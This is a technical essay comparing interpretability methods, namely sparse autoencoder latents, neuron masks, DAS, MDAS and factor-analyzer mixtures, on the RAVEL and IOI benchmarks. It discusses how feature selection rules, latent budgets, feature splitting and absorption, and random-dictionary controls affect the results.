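A classifier can select latents that the language model doesn't use. Suppose latents A and B are active only on European cities, and the language model uses only B to answer questions about continents. When active, A has a value of 10 and B has a value of 5. A weight of 0.4 on A therefore adds 4 points to the classifier's score for Europe, as does a weight of 0.8 on B. The L1 penalty is half as large for A, so the classifier keeps A and drops B unless the latents are rescaled first. Swapping A then has no effect on the answer. A mask trained on swaps would favor B, because swapping B changes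 the answer.

Redundancy causes a similar problem. If ten latents all signal Europe and the model adds them up, one may be enough to predict the continent, but a swap has to move most of the ten.

The results for physical objects fit this account. On activations from layer 7, a linear classifier gets the biological category right for 90 per cent of the objects left out of its training. When Huang and colleagues swapped the selected SAE latents at that layer, the category changed as it should in only 7.9 per cent of cases, with an Isolation score of 94.2, which is close to the result of swapping no latents at all. DAS reached a Cause score of 52.0 and an Isolation score of 77.3 at the same layer, so it was possible to change the category there. However, the 90 per cent comes from a classifier on the raw activations, and the SAE may have lost some of the information in encoding them.

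A classifier can also select latents that carry more than the target attribute. Every verb in RAVEL has its own past tense, so predicting the past tense amounts to recognising the verb. Huang and colleagues report classifiers that predict it perfectly for verbs they have seen but never for new ones. Latents that identify a verb will also carry its meaning and pronunciation. On unseen templates, the latents selected for past tense changed it in 77.3 per cent of cases and left the other attributes alone in only 16.8 per cent. But plain DAS had a Cause score of 93.3 and an Isolation score of 8.7, so the classifier can't be the only reason for the poor isolation.

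### Three changes between the SAE and MDAS

MDAS beats the SAE by 11.5 points on unseen entities and 18.8 on unseen templates. This gap can't be attributed to the sparse dictionary's features alone, because MDAS also learns from swap outcomes instead of attribute values, and its training includes cases in which the answer should stay the same.

The adversarial probe offers a rough way to separate these. It searches for a subspace such that, once the subspace is removed, no linear classifier can recover the attribute from what remains. The evaluator then swaps that subspace. Like DAS, it builds its own linear directions. Like the SAE's selection step, it learns only from attribute values. Going from the SAE to MDAS by way of the probe gives these steps:

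| Step | What changes | Unseen entities | Unseen templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE to adversarial probe | The features | +0.2 | +4.1 |
| Adversarial probe to DAS | The training signal, from attribute values to swap outcomes | +7.7 | +6.4 |
| DAS to MDAS | The objective, which now includes "keep" cases | +3.6 | +8.3 |
| Total | | +11.5 | +18.8 |

Along this route, the features account for almost none of the gap on unseen entities and about a fifth of it on unseen templates. The features may still matter more than these shares suggest, because the near tie between the SAE and the probe is an average over large differences that cancel. For example, the probe leads by 7.6 points on Nobel laureates, and the SAE leads by 6.2 on verbs. The size of each step also depends on the order of the steps. If attribute labels are a poor guide to what the model uses, they will produce poor feature sets from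 good and bad dictionaries alike, and the difference between the dictionaries will show only under a better selection method.

Training a mask over the SAE's latents using swap outcomes would have settled this, but Huang and colleagues trained masks only over neurons.

Their results do say a lot about the "keep" cases. Most of the gain from DAS to MDAS on unseen entities comes from cities, where the score rises from 62.1 to 73.4. Laureates and occupations gain 4 or 5 points, physical objects are flat and verbs lose a little. The three relevant results for a city's country are:

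| Features for "country" | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, picked by classifier | 70.0 | 40.4 | 55.2 |
| DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 | 57.0 |
| MDAS | 65.6 | 82.7 | 74.2 |

The SAE latents change the country more often than MDAS does. They score lower on Isolation because the classifier that selected them, like plain DAS, was not trained to preserve the other attributes, so it could pick latents that also carry the continent and the language. MDAS was trained to preserve those attributes, and this difference in training explains most of the 19-point gap between the SAE and MDAS on this attribute.

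Adding "keep" cases helped neuron masks less, by 1.5 points on unseen entities and 4.1 on unseen templates. One likely reason is that a mask can only include or exclude the whole of a neuron that carries both country and continent, while DAS can rotate its directions away from the continent. By the same logic, a multi-task mask over SAE latents should do well to the extent that the dictionary separates country and continent into different latents, as it is supposed to.

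### The same mask over neurons, components and latents

Mueller and colleagues ran the missing kind of comparison on newer models. They first write a small causal model of the task that specifies which quantities determine the answer. For RAVEL, the causal model takes the city and the question as input, looks up the city's continent, country and language, and outputs the one requested. They then make the same swap in the causal model and in the language model, and count how often their answers match.

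Mueller and colleagues also use the causal model's outputs as training labels. They train a mask over neurons, principal components or SAE latents so that the language model's output after the swap matches the causal model's. DAS trains its subspace on the same labels. On RAVEL, each method makes one pass over roughly 30,000 pairs, with no penalty on mask size. Because the base prompts are balanced, training rewards every method for leaving the neighbours unchanged as well as for changing the target. The SAEs are public, from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections. Each SAE edit adds back the part of the base activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

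The protocol thus removes two of the three differences between the SAE and MDAS in the 2024 comparison. The evaluators tried each layer in turn, using the better of two token positions, and these are the accuracies averaged over all layers:

| Features | Gemma-2 continent | Gemma-2 country | Gemma-2 language | Llama-3.1 continent | Llama-3.1 country | Llama-3.1 language | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
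| DAS | 75 | 57 | 62 | 75 | 58 | 63 | 65.0 |
| Neurons, with mask | 66 | 53 | 54 | 68 | 53 | 58 | 58.7 |
| SAE latents, with mask | 64 | 49 | 53 | 64 | 50 | 55 | 55.8 |
| Principal components, with mask | 63 | 47 | 50 | 62 | 48 | 53 | 53.8 |
| Full vector | 48 | 49 | 45 | 53 | 47 | 47 | 48.2 |

Even with a better selection rule, the SAEs score 8 to 11 points below DAS in every column, and 1 to 4 points below plain neurons. The only RAVEL results where SAE latents beat neurons are for continent and language in Gemma-2 2B, where they lead by one point when each method uses its best layer.

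SAEs do worse on the other tasks. Mueller and colleagues tested two sets of multiple-choice questions, looking for the position of the right answer and for the letter the model is about to print. Across the eight results for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, SAE latents trail neurons by about 10 points on average. Neurons score higher than SAE latents in all sixteen layer-averaged comparisons, including those on the addition task.

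In their discussion, Mueller and colleagues rank masks over SAE latents below every other method except the full swap and, on the small multiple-choice task, principal components. But in their RAVEL results, SAE latents beat principal components in all six columns. Principal components lose no information and still score lower there, so lost information can't be the only difference between good and bad features in this test. It also matters whether the variable lines up with coordinates that a mask can switch on and off.

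Results on the same three city attributes give a rough idea of how much of the 2024 gap was due to the classifier. On unseen entities, the results of Huang and colleagues average 50.8 for the SAE and 74.6 for MDAS, a gap of nearly 24 points. Under the shared mask, the gap between SAE latents and DAS is about 9 points, or 11 if each method uses its best layer. The multi-task neuron mask led the SAE by about 13 points in 2024, and leads it by 3 here.

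These comparisons suggest that the old protocol more than doubled the SAE's deficit. They are loose, because the language models and dictionaries also changed, and because the 2024 features had to leave five other city attributes unchanged instead of two. Still, it makes sense that a fair selection rule removes a large part of the gap, though a substantial part remains.

The remaining 9-point gap could mean that features learned without labels will always score lower than DAS, or only that sparse autoencoders learn the wrong features.

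### Unsupervised features that match DAS on continent

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, put a different unsupervised method through the same benchmark. A *mixture of factor analyzers* treats the space of activations as a set of overlapping regions, each with its own centre and a few directions along which activations in that region tend to vary. An activation $x$ in region $k$ has the form

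$$x = \mu_k + W_k z_k + \epsilon ,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, the columns of $W_k$ are its directions, $z_k$ holds the activation's position along them, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Training fits the regions to a collection of activations by maximising their likelihood, without labels. An SAE describes an activation as a sum of many directions that are available everywhere. The mixture describes it by the region it falls in and its position there.

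For the RAVEL test, Shafran and colleagues fitted a mixture at each layer, with 25 or 50 regions and 10 or 20 directions per region. They then learned a mask from the benchmark's counterfactual pairs. A routing step finds the most likely region for an activation, and the mask is applied to the region's identity and the activation's coordinates within it.

The table gives their best-layer scores beside the DAS scores they compare against, which they say they took directly from Mueller and colleagues. The last two columns give averages over layers. For the mixture, these are computed from the layer-by-layer scores that Shafran and colleagues report.

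| Model and attribute | Mixture, best layer | DAS, best layer | Mixture, layer average | DAS, layer average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, continent | 85.7 | 84.2 | 78 | 75 |
| Gemma-2, country | 60.0 | 67.7 | 53 | 57 |
| Gemma-2, language | 64.0 | 69.7 | 57 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1, continent | 81.6 | 81.1 | 79 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1, country | 62.8 | 64.1 | 59 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1, language | 67.3 | 69.1 | 63 | 63 |

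Shafran and colleagues conclude that the mixture beats DAS on continent, but that claim is fragile at the best layer. The baselines they copied differ slightly from the published ones, in which DAS scores 85 for Gemma-2 and 83 for Llama-3.1. Compared with those scores, the mixture is less than a point better on Gemma-2 and is worse on Llama-3.1. The mixture's scores are also the best from several combinations of settings on the benchmark's validation data, while Mueller and colleagues did not tune DAS exhaustively.

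The mixture compares better with DAS on layer averages. It leads by 3 or 4 points on continent for both models, and on Llama-3.1 it is roughly level with DAS on the other two attributes. Its best-layer scores are also 4 to 14 points higher than those of SAE latents on all six RAVEL results. So features built without labels can come close to DAS, and sometimes beat it.

The reason this works is less clear. The regions can't be the whole reason, because a single factor analyzer, with one set of directions for all activations, did just as well on RAVEL. The directions aren't essential either, since on Gemma-2 a mask limited to the regions' centres scored 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country, about the same as the full mixture.

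Another possible explanation is the training data. Shafran and colleagues fitted these mixtures to the benchmark's own training prompts, which are all about cities, whereas the public SAEs learned from general text. Differences between continents may well be among the largest patterns in the city prompts, and a mixture with a few dozen regions would capture them before it separated 158 countries. This would fit with continent being the mixture's best attribute. But the training data can't be the whole explanation either, because a mask over principal components, which also appear to come from the task's own activations, reached only 70 and 74 for continent at the best layer.

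The remaining factor is the small number of features, since choosing among a few dozen coordinates is much easier than choosing among thousands. Training an SAE with a few dozen latents on the same city prompts, and masking it in the same way, would show how much of the mixture's advantage comes from its geometry. Without that run, the result is stronger evidence about what unsupervised features can do when fitted to the task than about whether regions are better than sparse directions.

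The multiple-choice results, where the target was the position of the right answer, suggest some limits. The mixture scored 80.2 on Gemma-2 and 70.5 on Llama-3.1, well below DAS, which scored about 92 on both. A single factor analyzer scored only 35, so the regions did matter for this variable. Using the centres alone lowered the Gemma-2 score from 80 to 39.

### Is the mask doing the work?

One objection to all of these results is that the mask is itself a supervised model. With thousands of trainable parameters, it might find a combination that works in any large set of directions, and the score would then be weak evidence of what the SAE learned.

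The strongest form of this objection, that the mask can make up for any set of features, is wrong. If it were true, all the masked featurizers would score alike, and those of Mueller and colleagues don't. When they looked for the answer letter in Gemma-2 on the small multiple-choice task, neurons scored 11 points higher than SAE latents and 27 points higher than principal components. The mixture is also evidence against the objection, since it scores higher than an SAE while giving the mask far fewer features to combine.

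Chanin's audit compared four closely related SAE designs, each trained with three random seeds, on 34 metrics. Only seven metrics, including RAVEL's Disentangle score, showed differences between the designs that were clearly larger than chance would produce. A mask that could fit anything would have removed such small differences.

A weaker version of the objection survives. The mask may still contribute a good part of the score, even though the features matter too. A calculation with meaningless features shows how large that part could be. Suppose a model stores the continent along one direction in a space with $d$ dimensions, and the evaluator offers the mask $d$ random axes at right angles to one another. The direction's component along each axis is then roughly a normal random number with variance $1/d$. If the mask selects every axis on which that component is larger than $a/\sqrt{d}$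 in absolute value, the selected axes together contain a share

$$2\bigl[a\,\varphi(a) + 1 - \Phi(a)\bigr]$$

of the direction's squared length, where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution. Setting $a = 0.674$ selects half of the axes, and the share comes to 0.93. The swap would therefore move the continent 93 per cent of the way from the base city to the source city. An unrelated attribute, stored along some other direction, would move about 50 per cent of the way.

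So a mask over random axes could change the target attribute nearly every time and still leave the others unchanged fairly often, depending on how far an attribute has to move before the model's answer flips. It would score above 50 without any meaningful features. Training on "keep" cases would raise the score further, because the mask could then avoid the axes that matter most to the other attributes. An SAE's latents are neither random nor at right angles, so the 93 per cent figure doesn't apply to them. Still, the calculation shows that a score in the high fifties isn't enough to establish that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

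Neurons already serve as a rough control. The architecture does not require a model to store the continent on particular neurons in the residual stream, so a mask over neurons partly tests how well a mask works on arbitrary axes. SAE latents do not beat the neuron mask in any of the sixteen layer averages. The control is imperfect, however, because training can favour some neurons over others, and the neurons' lead over principal components suggests that these axes may not be arbitrary.

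A better control would apply the same mask training to a random dictionary. Mueller and colleagues include random baselines in the half of their benchmark about finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task, but not in the half that compares featurizers. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Shafran and colleagues list a random dictionary among their RAVEL baselines.

Chanin describes three controls that would suit this purpose, built by damaging a trained SAE:

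- One replaces all of its weights with random numbers.
- Another does the same but adjusts the activation threshold until about 25 latents are active at a time, as in the original.
- The third shuffles the decoder directions among the latents. Each latent is then active on the same inputs as before but writes some other latent's direction into the model.

Chanin used these SAEs on artificial activations with known features, and left RAVEL out of that part of the audit because it needs a real language model to answer its questions. Researchers could still run the controls on a real model's activations, since a random dictionary doesn't need known features.

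The audit also shows that evaluators can miss a problem with a test if they only look at scores for finished SAEs. Two other tests in the suite of Karvonen and colleagues zero latents and check the effect on classifiers. When evaluators zeroed 500 latents, scores on both tests fell during training, so taken at face value they would rank an untrained SAE above a trained one. Chanin doesn't report such a decline for RAVEL.

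The shuffled dictionary would be the most informative control for the RAVEL results, because it keeps the trained encoder and breaks only the link between what a latent detects and what it changes. SAE latents averaged 55.8 under the shared mask. If a shuffled dictionary also scored about 56, the mask would explain that score. If it did no better than an empty swap, the SAE's improvement over the empty swap would be due to the dictionary, and the comparison with neurons would be between two sets of real features.

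## How many latents may be combined

Every selection rule has a setting that controls how many features it returns. This setting is the penalty strength for a classifier or a mask, and the number of directions for DAS. Depending on the setting, the same rule and dictionary can give a swap that changes almost nothing or almost everything.

### Larger sets raise Cause and lower Isolation

Neurons are at right angles to one another, and so are principal components, so adding one to the swapped set never reduces how much of an attribute's direction the set covers. Each addition tends to raise Cause by moving the target attribute further towards its value for the source city, but it also moves the neighbouring attributes further, which tends to lower Isolation. These trends are less consistent for SAE latents, which aren't at right angles, because a new latent can partly cancel the effect of one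 already in the set.

Huang and colleagues tested each method with feature sets of three sizes, from about 1 per cent of its features to about 50 per cent. Larger sets generally scored higher on Cause and lower on Isolation.

Whether adding latents improves Disentangle depends on how many other attributes the benchmark tests. Suppose the extra latents always change the target attribute but also always change one other attribute. RAVEL's cities have five other attributes, so Cause gains 100 points, Isolation loses 20, and Disentangle, their average, rises by 40. With only two other attributes, Isolation loses 50 and Disentangle rises by 25. Larger sets therefore lower Isolation less when most of the other attributes tested are unrelated to the target.

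The best size also varied by method. For PCA, it was usually the largest tried. For DAS and MDAS, Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 directions, and the larger sizes, such as 512 or 2,048, scored higher for most attributes. They also stress that MDAS can score well with only 4 per cent of the dimensions, or about 160 directions. Multi-task neuron masks generally did best with no size penalty, because the "keep" cases already discourage large masks.

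### One average, two kinds of set

For SAEs, Huang and colleagues varied the penalty on the classifier that picks the latents, and found that the best value differed between attributes. These are the resulting scores for cities left out of training, with MDAS for comparison:

| Target attribute | SAE Cause | SAE Isolation | SAE Disentangle | MDAS Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 15.2 | 82.5 | 48.9 | 80.7 |
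| Country | 70.0 | 40.4 | 55.2 | 74.2 |
| Language | 5.0 | 91.8 | 48.4 | 69.1 |
| Latitude | 17.4 | 92.1 | 54.8 | 69.5 |
| Longitude | 21.2 | 93.3 | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| Time zone | 13.6 | 91.1 | 52.4 | 77.7 |
| Average | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 | 73.4 |

Swapping the language latents changes almost nothing, including the language. Swapping the country latents usually changes the country, but more often than not it also changes the other attributes. The tuned penalty seems to have selected very few latents for language and many for country. The average score of 52.8 is close to the 50 that a method gets for swapping nothing.

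This inference from the scores is uncertain, because a large set of latents that the model doesn't use would also have low Cause and high Isolation. The number of latents behind each score would show whether it is correct.

If no available set of latents separates the attributes well, small and large sets will all score around 50, and the choice between them during tuning will depend on tiny differences. This may have happened with the biological category of physical objects. The swap on unseen entities, described earlier, changed almost nothing and had a Disentangle score of 51.1. The swap on unseen templates scored 70.0 on Cause and 39.9 on Isolation, for a Disentangle score of 55.0. The two Disentangle scores differ by only 4 points, although the swaps have almost opposite effects.

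The verb results show how averaging can hide this. On unseen entities, the SAE's Cause is 87.3 for past tense and 82.3 for the singular form, but only 3.5 for definition and 3.0 for pronunciation. The averages, 44.0 for Cause and 52.1 for Isolation, could be misread as meaning that each set of latents works about half the time.

Comparing methods at the same Cause score avoids some of these problems. For country, a plain neuron mask has a Cause score of 70.6 and an Isolation score of 44.8, so it preserves slightly more than the SAE latents do while changing the country equally often. The multi-task neuron mask is better on both, at 73.0 and 58.6. For language, no other method has a Cause score near the SAE's, which is about 5. MDAS scores about 5 points lower than the SAE on Isolation and 47 points higher on Cause.

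### Splitting and absorption

Even a perfect selection rule may need many latents, because sparse training tends to divide concepts up. In *feature splitting*, for example, a small dictionary might have one latent for European cities, while a larger one has separate latents for French, German and Italian cities. A person can easily interpret each of these, but to change a city's continent, an evaluator has to swap all of them, and each one also encodes the country.

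Makelov and colleagues give a reason to expect splitting. They built artificial activations that fall into two clusters, which two latents would naturally describe. They found that an SAE with many suitably chosen random latents had a lower training loss than one with two latents. Such a solution exists for any strength of the sparsity penalty, even with unlimited data, so more training data wouldn't necessarily prevent splitting.

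*Feature absorption* is a related effect that occurs when one concept implies another. Every Indian city is in Asia, so a dictionary with separate latents for India and Asia activates both on Mumbai. Karvonen and colleagues explain that the Asia latent is redundant there. The SAE can be sparser if the India latent also represents Asia and the Asia latent activates only on Asian cities outside India.

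A small calculation shows what the SAE gains. Let $a$ and $i$ be orthogonal unit vectors for Asia and India, respectively. Suppose Mumbai's activation is $a + i$ and Tokyo's is $a$, ignoring anything specific to Japan.

- With separate latents for $a$ and $i$, Mumbai activates both at a value of 1. The sum that the sparsity penalty multiplies is 2.
- With absorption, the India latent has the direction $(a+i)/\sqrt{2}$. Mumbai activates it at $\sqrt{2}$ and leaves the Asia latent off, so the sum is about 1.41.

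Both dictionaries reconstruct Mumbai and Tokyo exactly, and Tokyo's sparsity penalty is 1 in either case. The encoder can keep the Asia latent off for Mumbai by subtracting the activation's India component from its Asia component, which gives 0 for Mumbai and 1 for Tokyo. Absorption therefore lowers the training loss by reducing the penalty for Mumbai.

Suppose an evaluator wants to change Mumbai's continent to Europe without changing its country. The source is Paris, whose activation is $e + f$, where $e$ stands for Europe and $f$ for France. Europe has its own latent, which is active on Paris.

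| Features swapped | Separate latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and Europe latents | $e + i$: Europe, India kept | $a + i + e$: Asia and Europe together |
| Asia, Europe and India latents | $e$: Europe, India lost | $e$: Europe, India lost |
| DAS subspace containing $a$ and $e$ | $e + i$: Europe, India kept | $e + i$: Europe, India kept |

When the India latent has absorbed the Asia feature, the evaluator has to either leave Asia in place or remove India too. A better mask or a larger set of latents doesn't help, because a mask can only swap the India latent as a whole. DAS isn't affected, since it works on the activation directly. Absorption can therefore produce a gap between SAEs and DAS at every set size, while splitting alone mostly increases the number of latents an SAE needs.

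Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words beginning with S that might be active on 95 per cent of such words and inactive on an arbitrary 5 per cent, where other latents have absorbed the feature. In practice, they often found that the main latent was still weakly active and that several other latents made up the difference. An evaluator who looked only for the best "starts with S" latent would miss these other latents.

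### Editing with two, four or six latents

Makelov and colleagues designed their sparse-control test to measure how much an evaluator can change with only a few latents. In their task, GPT-2 small has to predict that John gave a book to Mary. They describe each prompt by three attributes: the correct answer (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two names comes first.

They begin with a dictionary built from labels. The feature for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where this is true, minus the average over all prompts:

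$$u_{\text{answer}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\,a \mid \text{answer} = \text{Mary}\,] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

They compute a feature in this way for every value of every attribute, using 20,000 prompts. The overall average plus one feature per attribute then approximates any activation on the task. To change Mary to Mike, they subtract the Mary feature and add the Mike feature, so each edit uses two features.

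For an SAE, they also need a prompt that is identical except for the attribute being edited. Let $a_{\text{base}}$ be the activation on the original prompt and $a_{\text{new}}$ the activation on the changed one. The search picks a set $R$ of latents to remove, from those active on the original, and a set $N$ to add, from those active on the changed prompt. It looks for the choice that minimises

$$\Bigl\lVert a_{\text{base}} - \sum_{j \in R} \alpha_j u_j + \sum_{j \in N} \beta_j u_j - a_{\text{new}} \Bigr\rVert_2 ,$$

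with at most $k$ latents in the two sets together. Here $u_j$ is a latent's decoder direction, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are its activation values on the two prompts. An exact search would be too slow in general, so Makelov and colleagues use a greedy approximation. The search uses neither the meanings of the latents nor the model's output.

The edits are applied to groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, because changing a single head often has little effect. An edit counts as accurate if the model then predicts the same token as it would with $a_{\text{new}}$ in place of $a_{\text{base}}$. The evaluation also measures how much of the SAE's reconstruction the removed latents account for. This figure is close to 1 when an edit removes nearly all of the reconstruction.

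| Dictionary | Features changed per edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Built from labels | 2 | Over 80 per cent accuracy wherever the test was informative |
| SAE trained on task prompts | 2, 4 or 6 | Can change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer |
| SAE trained on web text | Often 32 or more | Needs this many for a statistically significant effect, and often discards much more than the labelled edits do |
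| SAE trained on task prompts, with random decoder directions | As for the other SAEs | Much worse than the ordinary task SAEs, about the same as the web-text SAEs |

The test says little about the repeated name, since doing nothing often gives the same prediction as a full replacement.

The web-text result is less favourable than the figure of 32 latents may suggest. Most of those SAEs had between 2 and 12 active latents per token on web text. If the numbers were similar on the task prompts, the original and changed prompts would have at most about 24 active latents between them, so a budget of 32 would allow the search to replace the entire reconstruction. Some of these edits discarded nearly all of it, which fits this explanation.

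The SAE with random directions is a control. Its decoder directions stay fixed at their random starting values, so training can adjust only how it uses them. Ordinary task SAEs do much better than this control, so their success at small budgets must depend on the directions they learned. The web-text SAEs don't do much better than the control.

A larger budget can't fix one of the failures, because the dictionary lacks the latents that the edit needs. This failure occurred in the queries of one attention head (the vectors it uses to decide which tokens to attend to), where both names affect the model's output. The task SAEs found many latents for individual answer names but few for repeated names. Makelov and colleagues suspected that the answer's features were crowding out the others because they were slightly larger. The more they artificially shrank the answer's features, the more latents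 the SAEs found for the repeated name. They call this crowding out *feature occlusion*.

### The same budget with better dictionaries

Makelov and colleagues had not tuned their SAEs thoroughly, and they soon revised their verdict. In *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (2024), Makelov, Lange and Nanda wrote that their way of choosing SAEs had been "unfair to SAEs". They improved the training and, for each location in the model, chose the penalty and training checkpoint that produced edits closest to the desired activations.

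They then allowed each edit to exchange two latents, the same number as an edit with the labelled dictionary. Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, came close to the labelled features in accuracy and sometimes beat them, but their edits still removed a larger part of the activation. The researchers also tried top-k SAEs, which use a fixed number of latents per activation, and set that number to three to match the three attributes. These did better than gated SAEs in most comparisons. Makelov and colleagues accordingly conclude in the 2025 version of the original paper that newer SAEs are competitive with supervised features on this task.

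A very small budget does not by itself rule out good results for SAEs. The original deficit at small budgets came largely from the dictionaries, and much of it disappeared when the researchers trained and chose them more carefully.

However, these SAEs had advantages that they wouldn't have on RAVEL. The researchers trained them on the task's own prompts and chose among them by a measure closely tied to the test. The search could pick different latents for every prompt, which the follow-up acknowledges is generous to SAEs. The follow-up compared the latents with the labelled features and found substantial similarity for the answer name but less for the order of the names, probably because the SAEs had split the order into several latents. A search that chooses latents separately for each prompt can work around such splitting.

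This search is also harder to use on RAVEL. In the names task, the changed prompt differs from the original in one attribute, so the difference between the two activations shows what to change. Tokyo differs from Paris in nearly every attribute, so a search that moved Paris's activation as close as possible to Tokyo's would change all of them. To change only the continent, the search would need an activation for a city just like Paris but in Asia, and no such city exists. RAVEL evaluators therefore have to learn from many pairs which latents encode the continent, as they do when training a mask.

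The labelled dictionary is also a different baseline from DAS. It consists of averages, and Makelov and colleagues didn't train it on the outcomes of swaps. Matching the dictionary with two SAE latents therefore doesn't show that an SAE would match DAS with two directions.

### Fixed budgets in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues limit the number of latents in three of their tests. In *sparse probing*, they train a classifier on only the 1, 2 or 5 latents whose average activation differs most between texts that have a property and texts that don't. The test covers 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a profession, a language or the sentiment of a review.

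Karvonen and colleagues report that the advantage of SAEs over principal components in this test grows substantially as the number of latents rises from one to five. They suggest that SAEs may be especially good at capturing concepts that need several latents. The comparison they emphasise uses only the single best latent, so it understates how useful the dictionary is to someone willing to use five.

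The other two are the zeroing tests described earlier, with budgets of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 latents. When the evaluators remove gender latents to correct a biased classifier for professions, they score the improvement as

$$\frac{\text{accuracy after removal} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{accuracy of a classifier trained on profession} - \text{accuracy before}} .$$

Suppose the biased classifier is right 65 per cent of the time on balanced data, and a classifier trained properly on profession is right 95 per cent. If removing 20 latents raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 80 per cent, the score is 0.5. In the other test, the score is how much more accuracy the classifier for the targeted class loses than the other classifiers do.

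The ranking of SAE designs was consistent from 5 to 50 latents but not at 500. Chanin's finding that scores on both tests fell during training was also based on 500 latents. Results with this many latents may therefore be weak evidence of whether an SAE has isolated a concept.

These tests don't show how a cap would affect the gap with DAS. They also choose latents using labels and score them mostly with classifiers, so a latent could score well even if the language model doesn't use it.

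### What should count towards the cap

A cap of 20 seems clear until an evaluator has to decide what to count. Take an invented SAE with 16,384 latents for activations with 4,096 entries. On average, 80 latents are active per token, and a mask selects 1,640 of the latents. The same set looks very different depending on the measure:

| What is counted | Size |
|---|---|
| Latents in the set | 1,640 |
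| Share of the dictionary | 10 per cent |
| Dimensions the decoder directions can span | Up to 1,640, or 40 per cent of the space |
| Selected latents active on one token | About 8, if they are typical |
| Latents whose values change in one swap | Up to about 16 |

To understand how the dictionary represents continents, someone would have to read all 1,640 latents, but to understand why one swap turned Paris into an Asian city, they might need to read only 16. A cap on the size of the set therefore suits claims about the dictionary, and a cap on the number of latents that change suits claims about a single edit. Makelov and colleagues use the second kind of cap, so their budgets don't carry over directly to RAVEL's fixed sets.

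Setting the limit as a share of the dictionary is harder to justify. Huang and colleagues compare methods this way, but 1 per cent is 41 neurons or 164 SAE latents. At 50 per cent, the SAE set has 8,192 decoder directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, so it could span the whole space, while the same share of neurons spans exactly half of the dimensions.

A fixed number of latents may still be unfair to large dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues considered this possibility because, in most SAE designs, removing a fixed number of gender latents worked less well as the dictionary grew. They report that the decline persists whichever number they fix, over a range of numbers, and they suspect that splitting or absorption causes it. At least one design, the basic ReLU SAE, improved with size. Removing the same number of latents from two dictionaries, even for many different numbers, also doesn't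 keep the share removed constant. To do that, they could compare removing 5 latents from a dictionary of about 16,000 with removing 20 from one of about 65,000.

Dimensions are the most natural link to DAS. If $S$ is the selected set, swapping its latents changes the activation by

$$\Delta_{\text{SAE}} = \sum_{j \in S} \bigl(f_j^{\text{source}} - f_j^{\text{base}}\bigr)\, d_j ,$$

where $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, leaving reconstruction error aside. For DAS, the change is

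$$\Delta_{\text{DAS}} = W^\top W \bigl(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}\bigr).$$

With $k$ latents or $k$ DAS directions, the change to the activation always lies in a space of at most $k$ dimensions, so in this sense the two methods are equally flexible.

DAS has more freedom than an SAE to choose the space its $k$ directions span, because it can place them anywhere, while an SAE has to use directions from its dictionary. Choosing 20 latents out of 16,384 takes about 219 bits of information, whereas 20 DAS directions in Llama2-7B consist of 81,920 trained numbers. If DAS does better at the same $k$, some of its lead may come from this additional fitting.

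Variables with many values are also harder to represent with latents. If each country has its own latent, RAVEL's 158 countries need 158 latents. In principle, a model could represent all 158 countries as distinct points on a circle in two dimensions, and DAS could then swap the country using two directions. Whether this gives DAS an unfair advantage depends on the purpose. It would help someone who wants to edit the country, but someone who hoped to read the country off a labelled list would still have to work out which country each point represents.

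A test of compact, readable units should compare $k$ latents in total with $k$ DAS directions. Evaluators should also report DAS at its best size, to show how much the limit reduces its performance. Comparing at most 20 latents with a DAS subspace of 512 or 2,048 directions, the sizes that often did best for Huang and colleagues, would mainly measure the difference in size.

### Plotting the score against the number of latents

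No single budget suits everyone, so evaluators should plot Cause and Isolation separately over a range of budgets, perhaps from 1 latent to 500 and then with no limit. Here are invented results for two dictionaries, with continent as the target:

| Latents allowed | X: Cause | X: Isolation | X: Disentangle | Y: Cause | Y: Isolation | Y: Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
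| 50 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Dictionary X wins at 5 latents, the two tie at 50, and Y wins at 500. X concentrates the continent in a few latents, and adding more mostly disturbs the other attributes. Y spreads the continent over many latents, which still keep it fairly separate from the other attributes. A benchmark that reported results for only one number of latents could therefore rank either dictionary first, depending on the number chosen.

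If Cause rises with the budget but Isolation falls just as fast, absorption is a likely explanation, though the model itself may not separate the attributes. If Cause stays low at every budget, the dictionary may have no useful latents for the variable, as with the repeated names, or the search may have missed them. Adding the DAS directions to the dictionary, as suggested earlier, would help distinguish these last two explanations.

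The plot should include DAS at each number of directions and a random dictionary as a control. An SAE that beats the random dictionary with 5 latents but ties with it at 500 has learned something useful about the variable, even if its unrestricted score doesn't show this.

Evaluators should search separately for the best set of each size, such as 5, 50 or 500 latents, and measure the final scores on data not used in the search. This is more reliable than training one large mask and keeping its top latents, because the best small set may not be part of the best large one. If two latents represent nearly the same thing, a large set may include both, while a small set would do better to include only one of them and a different latent.

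This takes more computing time, but not a prohibitive amount. Karvonen and colleagues list about 45 minutes per SAE for their RAVEL test on a single consumer graphics card, so six budgets would take about four and a half hours.

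## How much labelled data and fitting each method gets

Huang and colleagues sort their methods by the kind of label each one learns from, not by how many labels or how much fitting it gets. An evaluator can set four quantities separately:

- *Attribute labels* are facts such as "Paris is in Europe", one for each entity and attribute.
- *Counterfactual pairs* combine two entities and a prompt with the answer expected after a swap.
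- *Trained parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts on the basis of those labels or pairs.
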